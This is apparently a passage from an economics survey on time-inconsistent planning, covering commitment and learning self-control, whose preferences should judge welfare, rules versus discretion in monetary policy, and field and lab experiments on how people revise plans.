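### Learning how much commitment one needs

The analysis so far assumes that the date-0 planner knows β. Ali (2011), in *Learning Self-Control*, asks whether people would learn β from experience. In the model, a far-sighted planner decides each period whether to commit or to leave the choice to a short-sighted "doer", as in Shefrin and Thaler's account.

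Suppose exercise brings a benefit of 0.8 and has a daily cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A person who commits to exercising every day gains 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average. A free person with perfect self-control exercises only when the cost is below 0.8, and gains 0.32 on average. But if the doer counts only half the benefit, a free person exercises only when the cost is below 0.4, and gains 0.24. Freedom is better than commitment if the doer counts more than three-quarters of the benefit.

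In this model, the planner learns about the doer only on days without commitment. Someone who overrates their self-control stays free, keeps learning, and eventually corrects the mistake, but someone who underrates it may commit every day and never find out. A run of bad days early on could lead even someone with good self-control to commit permanently. Ali also shows that the loss from this mistake disappears as the planner becomes perfectly patient, because a patient planner accepts many lapses in order to learn.

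A savings floor is a partial commitment that leaves people free to save more, and someone who sometimes does so learns that temptation is weaker than they feared. Ali proves that, in a standard savings problem with an illiquid asset, people eventually choose the floor they would have chosen if they had known themselves perfectly from the start. A planner who is unsure of β therefore has another reason to prefer a floor to a fixed path, from which they would learn nothing about β.

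People may not choose the commitment that suits them at first. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) reports an experiment in which some borrowers had to repay on a schedule and others could choose whether to. It estimates that people who declined the schedule would have benefited from it. Answers to hypothetical survey questions about present bias did not predict who chose the schedule, and did not support the obvious explanation that those who declined were naive about their present bias, though such questions measure present bias only roughly.

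### When impatience is not a mistake

In the table's impatience case, the change at date 1 counts as a departure from what the planner really wants. In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026), by contrast, the borrower privately draws a new discount factor each period. The borrower knows this will happen and accepts each draw as the right guide for that period, so preferences are time-consistent.

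Such a borrower can look present-biased. In one of their examples, the discount factor is 0.4 with probability 3/4 and 0.9 with probability 1/4. Offered 50 units of utility now or 100 next period, the borrower takes the 50 whenever the factor is 0.4. Offered the same choice for a later pair of periods, the borrower always prefers to wait, because the expected factor is 0.525, which makes the 100 worth 52.5.

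In Chatterjee and Garrett's model, lenders compete to offer long-term contracts. In equilibrium, borrowers who turn out impatient can consume earlier, but on worse terms. Heidhues and Kőszegi found similar penalties in 2010 and attributed them to borrowers' naivety about their present bias. Here the penalties arise even when borrowers predict their own impatience correctly. The contracts favour borrowers who turn out patient, because they value later consumption more, so impatient borrowers would be tempted to claim to be patient. To deter them, the contracts make patient borrowers wait longer to consume. Borrowers therefore often consume too late by their own standard, whereas in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model they consume too early. If borrowers' beliefs are correct, a regulator who knows no more than the lenders cannot improve on the outcome.

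In the running example, this way of judging reverses the ranking. Suppose the date-0 planner would accept the new weight of 1/4 on date 2 as correct. Changing from equal weights to weights of 1, 1 and 1/4 raises the score of the naive path 40/53.3/26.7 from 36.92 to 42.35, while the original plan still scores 40.

Suppose the date-0 planner expects the date-1 planner to ask for 53.3, but cannot tell whether the reason will be impatience or a real need that makes date-1 spending count four times as much. Granting the request lowers utility by 1/160 if the reason is impatience and raises it by 1/80 if the need is real. The date-0 planner should therefore leave the choice open if the probability of a real need is greater than one third.

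### Whose preferences should judge

A planner who knows all the facts may still have to choose between two sets of preferences. Economists usually judge outcomes by consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices show what is good for them. Strotz thought that it "has no meaning in the context of the dynamic decision-making problem", because a person at different dates amounts to different people. He compared the person to a family of brothers who live off an estate. The oldest decides how to share the proceeds, and each year he dies and the next oldest takes over. The current head might set up a trust that his successors cannot revoke, or favour now the brothers who will lose out later. An outsider who wants to respect the family's wishes cannot tell which brother to listen to.

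Strotz nevertheless suggested, as a practical matter, trusting people's choices about periods that begin a couple of years ahead. This works well in the present-bias case. It supports the equal split between dates 1 and 2, which the planner preferred when both were still in the future. It does not support spending 60 at date 0, which is the kind of immediate gain at the expense of the future that worried Strotz. A planner asked some years earlier would have wanted 40/40/40.

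The suggestion does not settle the impatience case either way. It seems to favour the date-0 planner, who wanted 40 at each of dates 1 and 2 when both were still to come, over the date-1 planner, who prefers 53.3/26.7 but is choosing for the present. But Strotz trusted people's choices only if they were "not ignorant of future facts", and the date-0 planner did not know about the coming impatience. If the plan had several more dates, we could also test the date-1 planner with a choice between two distant ones. If the planner weighted them equally, the impatience would be only a pull towards the present, and Strotz's reason for distrust would apply. If the planner still counted the later one for a quarter as much as the earlier, the new view would pass the same test as the old one, and the two would still disagree. The running example ends at date 2, so it cannot show which is true.

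According to Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, economists more often use one of two other standards. One is the Pareto criterion, under which a path is better than another only if no self objects and at least one prefers it. This leaves many pairs of paths unranked. In the impatience case, if only the planners at dates 0 and 1 count, the criterion rules out spending less than 40 or more than 53.3 at date 1 but doesn't rank the amounts in between.

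The other standard, long-run utility, judges the path after removing the extra weight on the present. Peitler and Schlag object that it violates the Pareto principle, but whether it does depends on how one describes the selves. In the present-bias case, where each self cares only about the present and the future, long-run utility equals the sum of the three selves' utilities with weights of 1, 3/4 and 9/16. Because these weights are positive, it cannot rank a path above one that every self prefers. Long-run utility doesn't work in the impatience case, because there is no constant extra weight on the present to remove.

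In *Liberal parentalism*, Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis ask how far someone who can intervene, such as a parent or a government, could go by making only changes that all of a person's selves would welcome. If the person is sophisticated, such changes almost always exist. In the present-bias case, for example, all the selves prefer the 54/40/26 compromise to the sophisticated path.

If the person is naive, there may be no such change, because they compare an intervention with what they wrongly expect. At date 0, the naive present-biased planner expects to follow 60/30/30, the best affordable path by date-0 weights. Any other path would disappoint the date-0 planner, but the date-1 planner would object to being held to 60/30/30. Just telling the planner the truth at date 0 lowers the score they expect from 45 to 42.39, the most a planner can achieve without binding the later self. Heifetz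 and colleagues suggest that in such cases the parent should intervene only in the way that minimizes the largest disappointment of any self.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses choices that may change what a person values, such as whether to adopt a child. He proposes that people facing such choices treat themselves as a collective of selves with different values and combine those selves' views. In the impatience case, this suggests a compromise between 40/40 and 53.3/26.7, but finding one requires a common scale for the two planners' utilities.

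To find a compromise between the two planners, Peitler and Schlag set each planner's utility at 0 for the worst available option and 1 for the best, then choose the option with the highest total. If the available options are the two favourites and everything between them, this gives about 46.9/33.1. Adding the option of 20/60, which neither planner would ever choose, changes both scales and moves the answer to about 43.5/36.5. Peitler and Schlag consider some dependence on the available options reasonable, since those options are part of the context for judging a compromise. But the date-0 planner can add or remove options by binding the date-1 planner, and so would have some control over what counts as fair.

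## Public policy when other people rely on the plan

The planners so far have spent their own money, and nobody else had to predict their choices. But a government's plan can become inconsistent even if the government discounts exponentially, because people act on what they expect the government to do. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, make this argument about a government that has constant tastes, shares the public's objective and faces no shocks.

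One of their examples is a flood plain where it is best overall that nobody builds, although if houses are already there, the government's best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. Suppose ten families would each gain 3 from living on the plain instead of at their next-best site, floods would do damage of 10 to each unprotected house, and levees would cost taxpayers 60. If the families were sure the government would never build levees, none would build houses there, because the gain of 3 is less than the damage of 10. But once all ten houses exist, spending 60 prevents damage of 100, so the government builds the levees. Each family can foresee this, so it gains by building if it expects the others to build too. Society ends up spending 60 to gain 30. A law against building on the plain would prevent this.

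Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but hardly anyone recommends this, because inventors would stop inventing. Economists ask instead how long patents should last. Kydland and Prescott argued that economists should treat inflation and taxes in the same way, comparing rules instead of asking what is best today.

Chari (1988) points out in *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design* that the inconsistency here, unlike in Strotz's problem, arises because there is more than one decision maker. In a version of Chari's main example, people can consume 100 now or save it and have 125 later. A government that can bind itself sets a 20% tax on the 125. Savers get back exactly 100, and the model assumes that people save when they are indifferent, so the government collects 25. But after people have saved, the government would rather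 take all 125 and tax wages less. People who foresee this save nothing, and the government has to raise all its revenue from wages.

### The term that a later policymaker ignores

Kydland and Prescott give the general argument for two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ be what people do in each period, and let p₁ and p₂ be the government's policies. Everyone wants to maximise the same objective, S(x₁, x₂, p₁, p₂). People look ahead in period 1, so x₁ = X₁(p₁, p₂). In period 2, x₂ = X₂(x₁, p₁, p₂).

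A government that waits until period 2 to choose p₂ takes x₁ as given. Its best choice satisfies

∂S/∂p₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂p₂ = 0.

A government that chooses p₂ at the start, and can bind itself, also takes account of how p₂ affects x₁. Its best choice satisfies

∂S/∂p₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂p₂ + ∂X₁/∂p₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0.

The later government ignores the last term, which is the effect of the expected policy on earlier behaviour multiplied by that behaviour's value to society. On the flood plain, it is the number of extra houses people build because they expect levees, multiplied by the harm each one does. The term is zero only if people in period 1 don't respond to p₂, or if a small change in their behaviour makes no difference to society.

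In *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, Stokey (2003) explains why even a benevolent government can get a bad result. This happens only when people's choices depend on the policy they expect and also affect others in ways that each person ignores. A family on the plain, for example, ignores what its house will cost taxpayers.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is best at each date, given what has already happened and that later governments will choose in the same way. They find it by working backwards, as Pollak did, so it is the sophisticated strategy applied to a government. Such a government looks ahead, but it still does worse than one that can bind itself to a plan.

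They also consider a government that doesn't understand how people respond. It estimates people's behaviour, chooses the best policy, finds that behaviour has changed, and estimates again. In most of their examples this process settled on the same consistent policy, but in some it made the economy less stable.

### Adding a shock

Kydland and Prescott applied the argument to inflation. Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, added shocks to a model of this kind. In a simple version, output relative to its normal level is

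y = π − πᵉ + ε,

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages, and ε is a surprise with mean zero and variance σ². Output rises if inflation is higher than people expected, because wages are then low relative to prices. The policymaker sees ε before choosing π, and wants to minimise

π² + (y − k)².

The target k is above zero, for instance because income taxes keep normal output below what society would like. This target is over-ambitious because people are not fooled on average, so policy cannot keep output above normal.

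If the policymaker replans each time, people have already formed their inflation forecast πᵉ when the policymaker chooses inflation, and the best choice is π = (πᵉ + k − ε)/2. People can work this out, and they expect ε to be zero on average, so their forecast satisfies πᵉ = (πᵉ + k)/2, which gives πᵉ = k. Inflation is therefore k − ε/2 and output is ε/2, so the loss is 2(k − ε/2)², which averages 2k² + σ²/2.

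If the policymaker is bound to zero inflation, people expect zero, output equals ε, and the average loss is k² + σ².

A policymaker bound to a contingent rule can promise to adjust inflation only in response to the shock. The best such rule is π = −ε/2, which splits the shock equally between inflation and output. People expect zero inflation, output is ε/2, and the average loss is k² + σ²/2.

In the table, k is 3. The small shocks are equally likely to take any value between −3 and 3, and the large ones any value between −8 and 8.

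| Policy | Inflation | Output | Expected loss | Small shocks (σ² = 3) | Large shocks (σ² = 21.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning each time | k − ε/2 | ε/2 | 2k² + σ²/2 | 19.5 | 28.7 |
| Fixed zero inflation | 0 | ε | k² + σ² | 12.0 | 30.3 |
| Contingent rule | −ε/2 | ε/2 | k² + σ²/2 | 10.5 | 19.7 |

Replanning lets the policymaker respond to the shock, which reduces the loss by σ²/2. But it also leaves the policymaker free to aim for k, and because people expect this, the loss rises by k². Replanning therefore beats the fixed rule only if σ² is greater than 2k², which is 18 here. The present-biased planner faced a similar trade-off and did better with a rigid path only if the chance of the bill was below 2/7.

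People in this model know roughly how large ε tends to be. If the possibility of a shock had never occurred to them, they would still expect the same inflation, because ε averages zero, and the losses from replanning and from the fixed rule would not change. The contingent rule would not be available, though, because nobody could have written a rule for a shock they had not thought of.

### Revising a path or breaking a promise

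Suppose people believe the policymaker will follow the contingent rule, and a shock of −2 arrives. Under the rule, inflation should be 1, but the policymaker would now prefer 2.5, because a surprise of 1.5 would raise output towards the target. A policymaker who knew about the shock and chose before people formed their expectations would choose 1. So raising inflation from 0 to 1 is a response to news, but raising it further to 2.5 breaks a promise.

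Kitagawa and Martinalli make the same distinction in their study of interest-rate paths. If every policy move surprises the public, the policymaker has no announcement to break. Choosing again after each shock can then only help, because the rest of the old path is still available. If the policymaker instead announces a path to change what people expect, which central banks call forward guidance, the announcement is itself the policy, and the policymaker is later tempted to break it. Kitagawa and Martinalli add that people would eventually notice a long run of surprises. In their exercise for US interest rates in 2006 and 2007, following the recommended path would have required large surprises in consecutive periods, which makes it harder to believe that the public would keep being surprised.

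*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026), by an author at an investment firm, models how AI agents revise plans. In the model, when replanning costs nothing, the only reason to keep a plan is that others depend on it.

Reputation can lead a policymaker to keep a promise even when no law requires it. Suppose k = 3 and there are no shocks. If people expect the promised zero inflation, breaking the promise cuts the loss from 9 to 4.5 in that period. If people then expect inflation of 3 forever, the loss is 18 instead of 9 in every later period. With exponential discounting, the promise is worth keeping as long as each period counts at least a third as much as the one before.

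This works less well when people cannot see what the policymaker saw. Inflation of 2.5 might be a broken promise after a shock of −2 or an honest response to a shock of −5. Stokey notes that if the public can observe policy only indirectly, it will sometimes stop trusting a central bank that has done nothing wrong. A bank that cannot bind itself may therefore prefer to manage an exchange rate, which everyone can see, rather than money growth, even if this gives it somewhat looser control of inflation. An unforeseen shock makes the problem worse, because the public has no agreed response to judge the bank against.

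### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets a policymaker override a rule in exceptional circumstances. Flood and Isard argue that a central bank can write down its responses to familiar disturbances, but not to rare events such as wars, market panics or sudden changes in commodity prices. After the stock market crash of October 1987, for example, people broadly agreed on the immediate response, but nobody was very confident about how much extra money to leave in the financial system once prices had settled. Flood and Isard propose that the bank follow a simple rule in normal times and override it, with some penalty to itself, when a large and poorly understood shock arrives.

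With the large shocks in the table, the best clause of this kind keeps inflation at zero for shocks between −4 and 4 and allows replanning outside that range. The average loss is 24.0, lower than under full replanning or the fixed rule but higher than the 19.7 under the contingent rule. With the small shocks, the best clause is one the bank never uses.

The clause changes behaviour even in normal times. People think the bank has a one-half chance of overriding the rule, so they expect inflation of 1. When the bank keeps inflation at zero, output is on average 1 below normal.

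It is also hard to set the right penalty. Flood and Isard assume that a suitable penalty makes the bank override the rule after large shocks and only then. But in this example, when people expect inflation of 1, the bank gains (ε − 4)²/2 from overriding. That is 32 for a shock of −4 and zero for a shock of 4, because a boom already brings output close to the target. A single penalty of 32 would therefore make the bank override the rule only in slumps.

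Whether a rule survives can also depend on what people expect, even when the penalty for breaking it is the same. Suppose there is no shock and the penalty is 10. If people expect zero inflation, the bank would gain only 4.5 by breaking the rule, so it keeps the rule. If people expect inflation of 3, keeping the rule would push output 3 below normal. The bank would then gain 18 by breaking the rule, so it breaks it, as people expected.

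Society can also choose who makes the decision. The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that society may do better with a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker weighs inflation twice as heavily as society does, average inflation is 1.5 instead of 3, and the average loss with large shocks falls from 28.7 to 23.1. But this banker responds too little to shocks. After a shock of −6, the banker sets inflation at 3.5, although society would by then prefer 5.25. A government can reduce this problem by keeping the right to dismiss the banker at some loss to itself. After an ordinary shock, dismissal is not worth that loss, so the banker acts freely. After an extreme shock, dismissal would be worth it, so the banker avoids being dismissed by allowing more of the inflation the government wants.

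An escape clause works better for unforeseen shocks than a fixed rule does because nobody has to describe the event in advance, but somebody must still decide whether a shock qualifies. Flood and Isard stress that society would have to think carefully about what counts as abnormal, and that their argument does not excuse central banks that announce a rule without taking it seriously.

### Promises that sometimes break

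Real governments keep some promises and break others. In *Loose Commitment in Medium-Scale Macroeconomic Models*, a Federal Reserve Board paper, Debortoli, Maih and Nunes assume that each quarter the central bank keeps its existing plan with probability γ and otherwise makes a new one. Everyone knows γ, so people's expectations are an average of the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities.

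In the inflation model, a bank that promises the contingent rule on these terms has an average loss of 2k²/(1 + γ) + σ²/2. A bank that keeps its word half the time (γ = 1/2) gets two-thirds of the benefit of full commitment. Debortoli and colleagues find the opposite pattern in a much more detailed model of the US economy, where most of the benefit comes only when γ is close to 1. If so, a bank with little credibility would gain little from a partial improvement, while a trusted bank would lose a lot from a small lapse. They note that an earlier, simpler model gave a different result, so the pattern seems to depend on the model.

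They also trace the effects of particular shocks. Suppose γ is 0.9 and workers' pay demands suddenly rise, pushing up inflation. The bank promises a long recession because the prospect holds down price rises today. It is most tempted to break this promise after about nine quarters, when inflation is already below target and output is at its lowest. If it does, it cuts interest rates and output recovers. After a change in government spending, by contrast, the bank can stabilise both inflation and output whatever its credibility, so it gains little from breaking the plan.

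New plans arrive at random in this model. The researchers call this a simplification, and suggest that changes in a bank's committee or outside political pressure might cause such breaks from the old plan. A severe shock does not make a break more likely, whereas an escape clause allows a break because a shock is severe. The bank's plan includes a response to every shock in the model, but none to events the model leaves out.

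Debortoli and Lakdawala (2016), in *How Credible Is the Federal Reserve?*, estimated γ for the United States at about 0.80, which implies a new plan every five quarters on average. They found that new plans were likely when Arthur Burns and Paul Volcker became chairmen of the Federal Reserve, but not when Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke did. Other likely dates were around 1994, when the Federal Reserve began announcing its interest-rate target, and 2008, when it began buying assets on a large scale. The 2008 date is hard to interpret because the method identifies new plans by departures from a plan that covered every shock in the model. A response to a crisis that nobody had planned for could therefore look the same as a broken promise.

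### Acting as if one had promised long ago

Flood and Isard's simple model makes replanning look better than it often is. In that model, a policymaker who replans responds to the shock exactly as the contingent rule requires and gets only average inflation wrong. Woodford (1999), in *How Should Monetary Policy Be Conducted in an Era of Price Stability?*, shows that replanning generally leads to the wrong response to shocks as well, even if the central bank has no over-ambitious target.

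In Woodford's example, firms set prices partly according to the inflation they expect next quarter. A temporary shock pushes up costs for one quarter. The best plan is to accept slightly lower output for several quarters, so that prices fall back towards their old level. Firms that expect this raise their prices less in the first place. But once the shock has passed, a bank that replans has no reason to carry on. The results match the three strategies closely:

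| Central bank | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Commits to the best plan | 0.65 |
| Replans, and knows that people expect it to | 0.84 |
| Announces the best plan each quarter as if people will believe it, then replans | 0.85 |

The bank in the last row is naive about its own future choices. It allows only a small fall in output because it counts on firms expecting low inflation later. Firms expect higher inflation than that, so inflation rises more than it does under the bank in the middle row.

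Woodford's remedy, which he calls the "timeless perspective", is for the bank to follow the pattern of behaviour it would have wished to commit to far in the past, given everything that has happened since. In the inflation model, a bank that draws up its best plan today, when people already expect zero inflation, will set inflation at 1.5 − ε/2 now and promise −ε/2 from the next period on. If it makes a fresh plan next period, it will find a reason for another exception, as a naive planner does. A bank that asks what it would have promised long ago sets −ε/2 now, and reaches the same answer whenever it repeats the calculation.

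Adopting this approach can increase the loss at first. Suppose people still expect inflation of 3 and there is no shock. Zero inflation puts output 3 below normal and the loss is 36, compared with 18 if the bank replans once more. If people believe the rule from then on, lower losses over the next two periods make up the difference. Woodford accepts that people may take longer to believe a new policy.

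An unforeseen shock is easier to deal with. Woodford argues that if something happens that the central bank's model did not include, or if the bank comes to believe in a better model, it should not feel bound by its earlier projected interest-rate path. It should instead ask what it would have wished to promise for such a case. He compares this imaginary promise to the imaginary contract in social contract theories of justice.

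However, the bank itself decides what it would have promised, and it may be tempted to treat an awkward quarter as unforeseen. Woodford does not think the bank needs a penalty to prevent this. He points out that central banks brought inflation down in the 1980s even though the temptation to inflate had not obviously disappeared. He does recommend that the bank publish the basic rule it means to follow and regularly explain any departures from it, so that the public can predict what it will do.

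## How people revise their plans: evidence from experiments and the field

Suppose a bank customer has 80 in savings at date 1 and had planned to withdraw 40 then and 40 at date 2, but instead withdraws 53.3 at date 1, leaving 26.7. The customer could have suddenly become impatient, since the planner in the impatience case prefers this division. A patient customer who received a surprise bill for 26.7 would also withdraw 53.3, half for the bill and half to live on. The bank's records would look the same in both cases. Researchers who study abandoned plans cannot distinguish such cases unless they find out both what people prefer and what has happened to them since they made the plan.

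### Surprise visits in Malawi

Giné, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Revising Commitments*, tried to measure both in rural Malawi. In early 2010 they asked 1,071 married couples who grew tobacco to divide 2,000 kwacha, roughly a month's wages, between two dates. Husbands and wives chose separately, by placing 20 beans in two dishes. Money left for the later date grew by between 10% and 100%. In half of the choices the dates were 1 and 31 days away, and in the other half they were 61 and 91 days away. One choice per couple, picked by rolling dice, was paid in dated vouchers to the person who had made it. The researchers had told participants they could not change the dates.

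If a roll of the dice had selected a choice about the distant dates, the researchers might return unannounced, 2 to 16 days before the first payment. They revisited 661 people, showed them their original division and let them choose again. The surprise was therefore the chance to revise their choice. The researchers recorded income shocks but did not create any.

Once free to do so, 65% of people changed their plan. Most changes were large, with 64% of these people moving at least four of the 20 beans. Only 52% of them moved money to the sooner date, and 48% moved it to the later one. Present bias can explain only the moves to the sooner date.

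Present bias does seem to explain some of the revisions. People who had looked present-biased in their original choices shifted more money to the sooner date at the revisit. Careless choosing could produce the same pattern, because someone who happens to put very little in the sooner dish will probably put more in it next time. Giné and colleagues therefore measured present bias only from choices that the dice had not selected, and the relationship remained. It was not statistically significant among the third of participants who responded more strongly to the return on waiting when the dates were distant. These people's needs may have differed between the two periods, for example because food runs short before the harvest, which can make people look present-biased without giving them any reason to revise.

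The timing of the visit provides better evidence because it was random. People whose visit came within six days of the first payment moved about 125 kwacha more to the sooner date than people visited earlier. Household shocks were about equally likely in both groups, so they probably don't explain the difference. The effect is modest, at about 6% of the money.

Deaths in the family and shortfalls in expected income did not significantly predict revisions, but this is weak evidence that shocks do not matter. Only about 2% of households had a death, and the study took place in Malawi's lean season, when the typical household expected almost no income and so had little to lose. Giné and colleagues acknowledge that they were unlikely to find an effect of income in this setting. They could more confidently rule out a large effect of pressure from a spouse or relatives. Everything they measured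 accounted for only about 5% of the variation in revisions.

These results count against the committed strategy, since most people dropped the old plan when they could. They do not show whether people were naive or sophisticated, because participants thought their first choice was binding. Even someone who expected to become impatient had good reason to choose the division that looked best at the time.

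### Asking for three choices

A third choice helps separate surprises from present bias. Suppose a person receives 30 at each of two dates, cannot save or borrow, and weights both dates equally. This person will split an extra 20 equally between the dates. A bill of 10 at the earlier date changes the best split to 15/5, which leaves 35 to spend at each date. A present-biased person who gives the later date a weight of about 0.6 also chooses 15/5, but only when the earlier date is close. The table shows what each person would choose in April and June.

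| | Choice in April for April and May | Choice in April for June and July | Choice in June for June and July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Surprise bill in June | 10/10 | 10/10 | 15/5 |
| Same bill, known since April | 10/10 | 15/5 | 15/5 |
| Present bias, no bill | 15/5 | 10/10 | 15/5 |

The person with the surprise bill and the present-biased person revise their plans in the same way in June, and they can be told apart only by their choice about April and May.

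Janssens, Kramer and Swart collected these three choices in 2012 from 240 adults in farming households in Kwara State, Nigeria (*Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*). Participants divided ten vouchers worth up to 2,000 naira in total, about three days' pay. As in Malawi, the second visit was a surprise.

In June, 43.8% of participants changed the choices they had made in April for the same dates. About 32% of all participants moved money to the sooner date and 12% moved it to the later one. Only a third of those who moved money to the sooner date had shown present bias in April. The others' changes looked more like responses to an unexpected expense.

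Janssens and colleagues then looked at participants who were probably short of cash. These people had lost more than 80% of their financial wealth between the visits and would have struggled to borrow 20,000 naira in an emergency. They made up at most a quarter of the sample, and 47% of them moved money forward without having shown present bias in April, compared with 18% of everyone else.

This is the clearest evidence that ordinary shortages of money can look like a failure of self-control. However, the researchers did not assign the losses at random, and they counted a loss whether or not the household reported a shock. Someone who spends too early also runs down their wealth, so present bias could have caused some of the losses. The April choices might not have revealed this bias, because the earliest payment was always a day away and a person tempted only by money available immediately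 would have appeared patient.

A surprise visit can also affect choices directly. Halevy points out that people who have been surprised may trust the experimenter less, or wonder whether something was wrong with their first answer, which makes it hard to know what they are reacting to. Janssens and colleagues reply that participants explained their June choices by how they would use the money, and never mentioned a lack of trust. They add that people who felt obliged to change something would have made small changes, equally often in both directions, which is not what happened in Nigeria. In Malawi most changes were not small, but they did go in both directions almost equally often, so some may have been attempts to do what the visitors seemed to want.

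Halevy dealt with this in his own experiment by varying what people knew in advance. He offered 117 first-year students in Vancouver a choice between $100 and an amount between $99 and $110 a week later, and also ran a version with a tenth of the money. The students chose for that week and for four weeks ahead, then chose again four weeks later. They knew from the start that they would choose twice and that a coin toss would decide which choice about the later weeks counted. Another 59 students knew only that the experiment had a second part. In the $100 version, 48% of the first group and 42% of the second made the same choice both times, so not knowing about the second choice seems to have made little difference.

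Of the 61 students in the first group who changed their minds, 37 moved towards the earlier payment. This split could be due to chance, and Halevy does not treat it as clear evidence of present bias. In the two groups combined, 59 of the 95 who changed their minds moved towards the earlier payment, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 40 times. There was probably a weak tendency towards the earlier payment.

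Only 8 of the 176 students matched the last row of the table exactly, choosing impatiently for the near dates both times and patiently for the distant ones. This test is strict, because a truly present-biased student who made one small slip would fail it. To check whether small slips explained their own results, Janssens and colleagues ignored differences of a single voucher. The correlation between looking present-biased in April and moving money forward in June rose from 0.13 to 0.20, which is still weak.

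Students may run short of cash too. In the first group, 25 students took every immediate payment in at least one of the $100 lists. They included 18 of the 37 students who moved towards the earlier payment. Excluding these 25 raises the share who made the same choice both times from 48% to 55%. Halevy interprets their choices as a sign that they needed cash, but did not record their finances, and very strong present bias would lead to the same choices.

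Other studies disagree about whether revisions favour the present at all. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (2012) found that people were as likely to switch from a smaller, earlier reward to a larger, later one as the reverse. It suggests that some of the evidence for hyperbolic discounting may have different psychological causes. Studies also disagree about whether measured patience changes with circumstances. According to Janssens and colleagues, Meier and Sprenger found that random noise could explain all the changes in their participants' patience over time. Krupka and Stephens found that patience varied with inflation and household income, though they used hypothetical choices.

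### Money and work

Choices about money may be a poor guide to how people plan their consumption. Someone with savings earning 5% should accept any delayed payment that grows by more than 5%, however impatient they are, because they can spend their savings in the meantime. Their choices then reflect the interest rate they face rather than their patience. This is less of a problem in Malawi and Nigeria, where few participants had easy access to banks or credit, than on a university campus. Choices about when to work don't have this problem, because people can't borrow effort from a bank.

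*Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) compares people's choices about money with their choices about when to do tedious tasks. Participants planned some of the work in advance and later chose again. The paper reports very little inconsistency over money but considerably more present bias over work. Participants who showed present bias in dividing up the work were also more likely to want a binding commitment, which suggests that some of them knew they were inconsistent.

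Halevy argues that the design may explain the difference. Participants made early decisions about work in the laboratory and later ones online, where starting or postponing a task might feel different. The early and late choices also had different chances of taking effect. Augenblick and colleagues ran a replication without this second problem, but Halevy notes that early and late choices then differed significantly only at high interest rates, when postponing tasks meant considerably more work.

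In Reddinger (2025), workers divided about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days before the working day and again when the work was about to start. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect than when it was not.

If this result holds more widely, the field experiments may have misclassified some people. In Malawi and Nigeria, each original choice had only a small chance of being carried out, whereas the choice at the revisit was certain to be. Someone tempted only by certain rewards would have looked patient at first and impatient later, as would someone who got an unexpected bill. Present bias could therefore explain a larger proportion of revisions than the original choices suggested.

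Unexpected events are a possible confounder in the work experiments. A student who receives an extra assignment has a good reason to put off tasks, even with perfectly consistent preferences. But unexpected events should also sometimes lighten people's workload, so they are less likely to explain a general tendency to postpone work.

### Naive, resolute or sophisticated?

John Hey and several co-authors have studied choices about risk to try to find out which strategy people use. Many people prefer £30 for certain to an 80% chance of £50, but prefer a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. This pattern, which is related to the Allais paradox, can make a person's plans inconsistent even when no time passes and nothing unexpected happens.

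Suppose such a person must choose between a slightly better version of the 25% chance of £30 and a game that ends with nothing three times out of four. Otherwise, the player chooses between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50. Before the game starts, the best plan is to play and then go for the £50, which gives a 20% chance of £50 overall. But a player who gets past the first stage will prefer the certain £30.

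- A naive person plays, and then takes the £30. Overall this amounts to a 25% chance of £30, which is worse than the improved version they turned down.
- A sophisticated person foresees this and takes the improved version.
- A resolute person plays and goes for the £50, as planned.

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, gave 50 students in York twelve problems, some with this structure, and had them bid for the right to play each one for real money. People often answer the same question differently when asked twice, so a single choice could easily misclassify someone. Hey and Lotito therefore worked out how each type would choose and bid, allowing for errors, and found which type best matched each student's 24 responses. Most students were naive or resolute, and slightly more were naive than resolute. Very few were sophisticated.

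Later experiments used a different task and found a different mixture of strategies. In *Dynamic decision making*, Hey and Panaccione (2011) asked people to divide €40 between two options. Chance then selected one option, and participants divided the money they had placed on it between two more. Most participants were resolute, a smaller but significant number were sophisticated, and few were naive.

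In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues repeated this with unknown odds. Participants had to estimate the odds from a box of squares that constantly changed between two colours. One group of 58 students in Bari had a chance of being paid for their decisions, and another group of 58 made hypothetical choices.

| Best-fitting type | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 57% | 67% |
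| Resolute | 36% | 24% |
| Myopic | 5% | 9% |
| Sophisticated | 2% | 0% |

People in the first row follow expected utility theory, so their plans never conflict with their later wishes and the choice of strategy makes no difference. Of the 25 paid students in the other rows, 21 were resolute.

There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. First, the sophisticated and expected-utility models fitted most participants almost equally well, and the method of comparison favours the expected-utility model because it has fewer parameters. Some people in the first row may therefore be sophisticated planners whose preferences are only slightly inconsistent. Second, Caferra and colleagues did not include a naive type in the sense used here, a planner who looks ahead to both stages and then reconsiders. Their "myopic" type treats each stage as if it were the last. Some of the resolute students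 might have fitted a naive type better.

Georgalos (2016) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from choices between investments with unknown odds. Among people whose choices were affected by not knowing the odds, most were sophisticated and only a few were naive or resolute. The studies used different tasks and statistical models, so it is hard to say which result is more representative. It seems unlikely that each person uses one fixed strategy across experiments.

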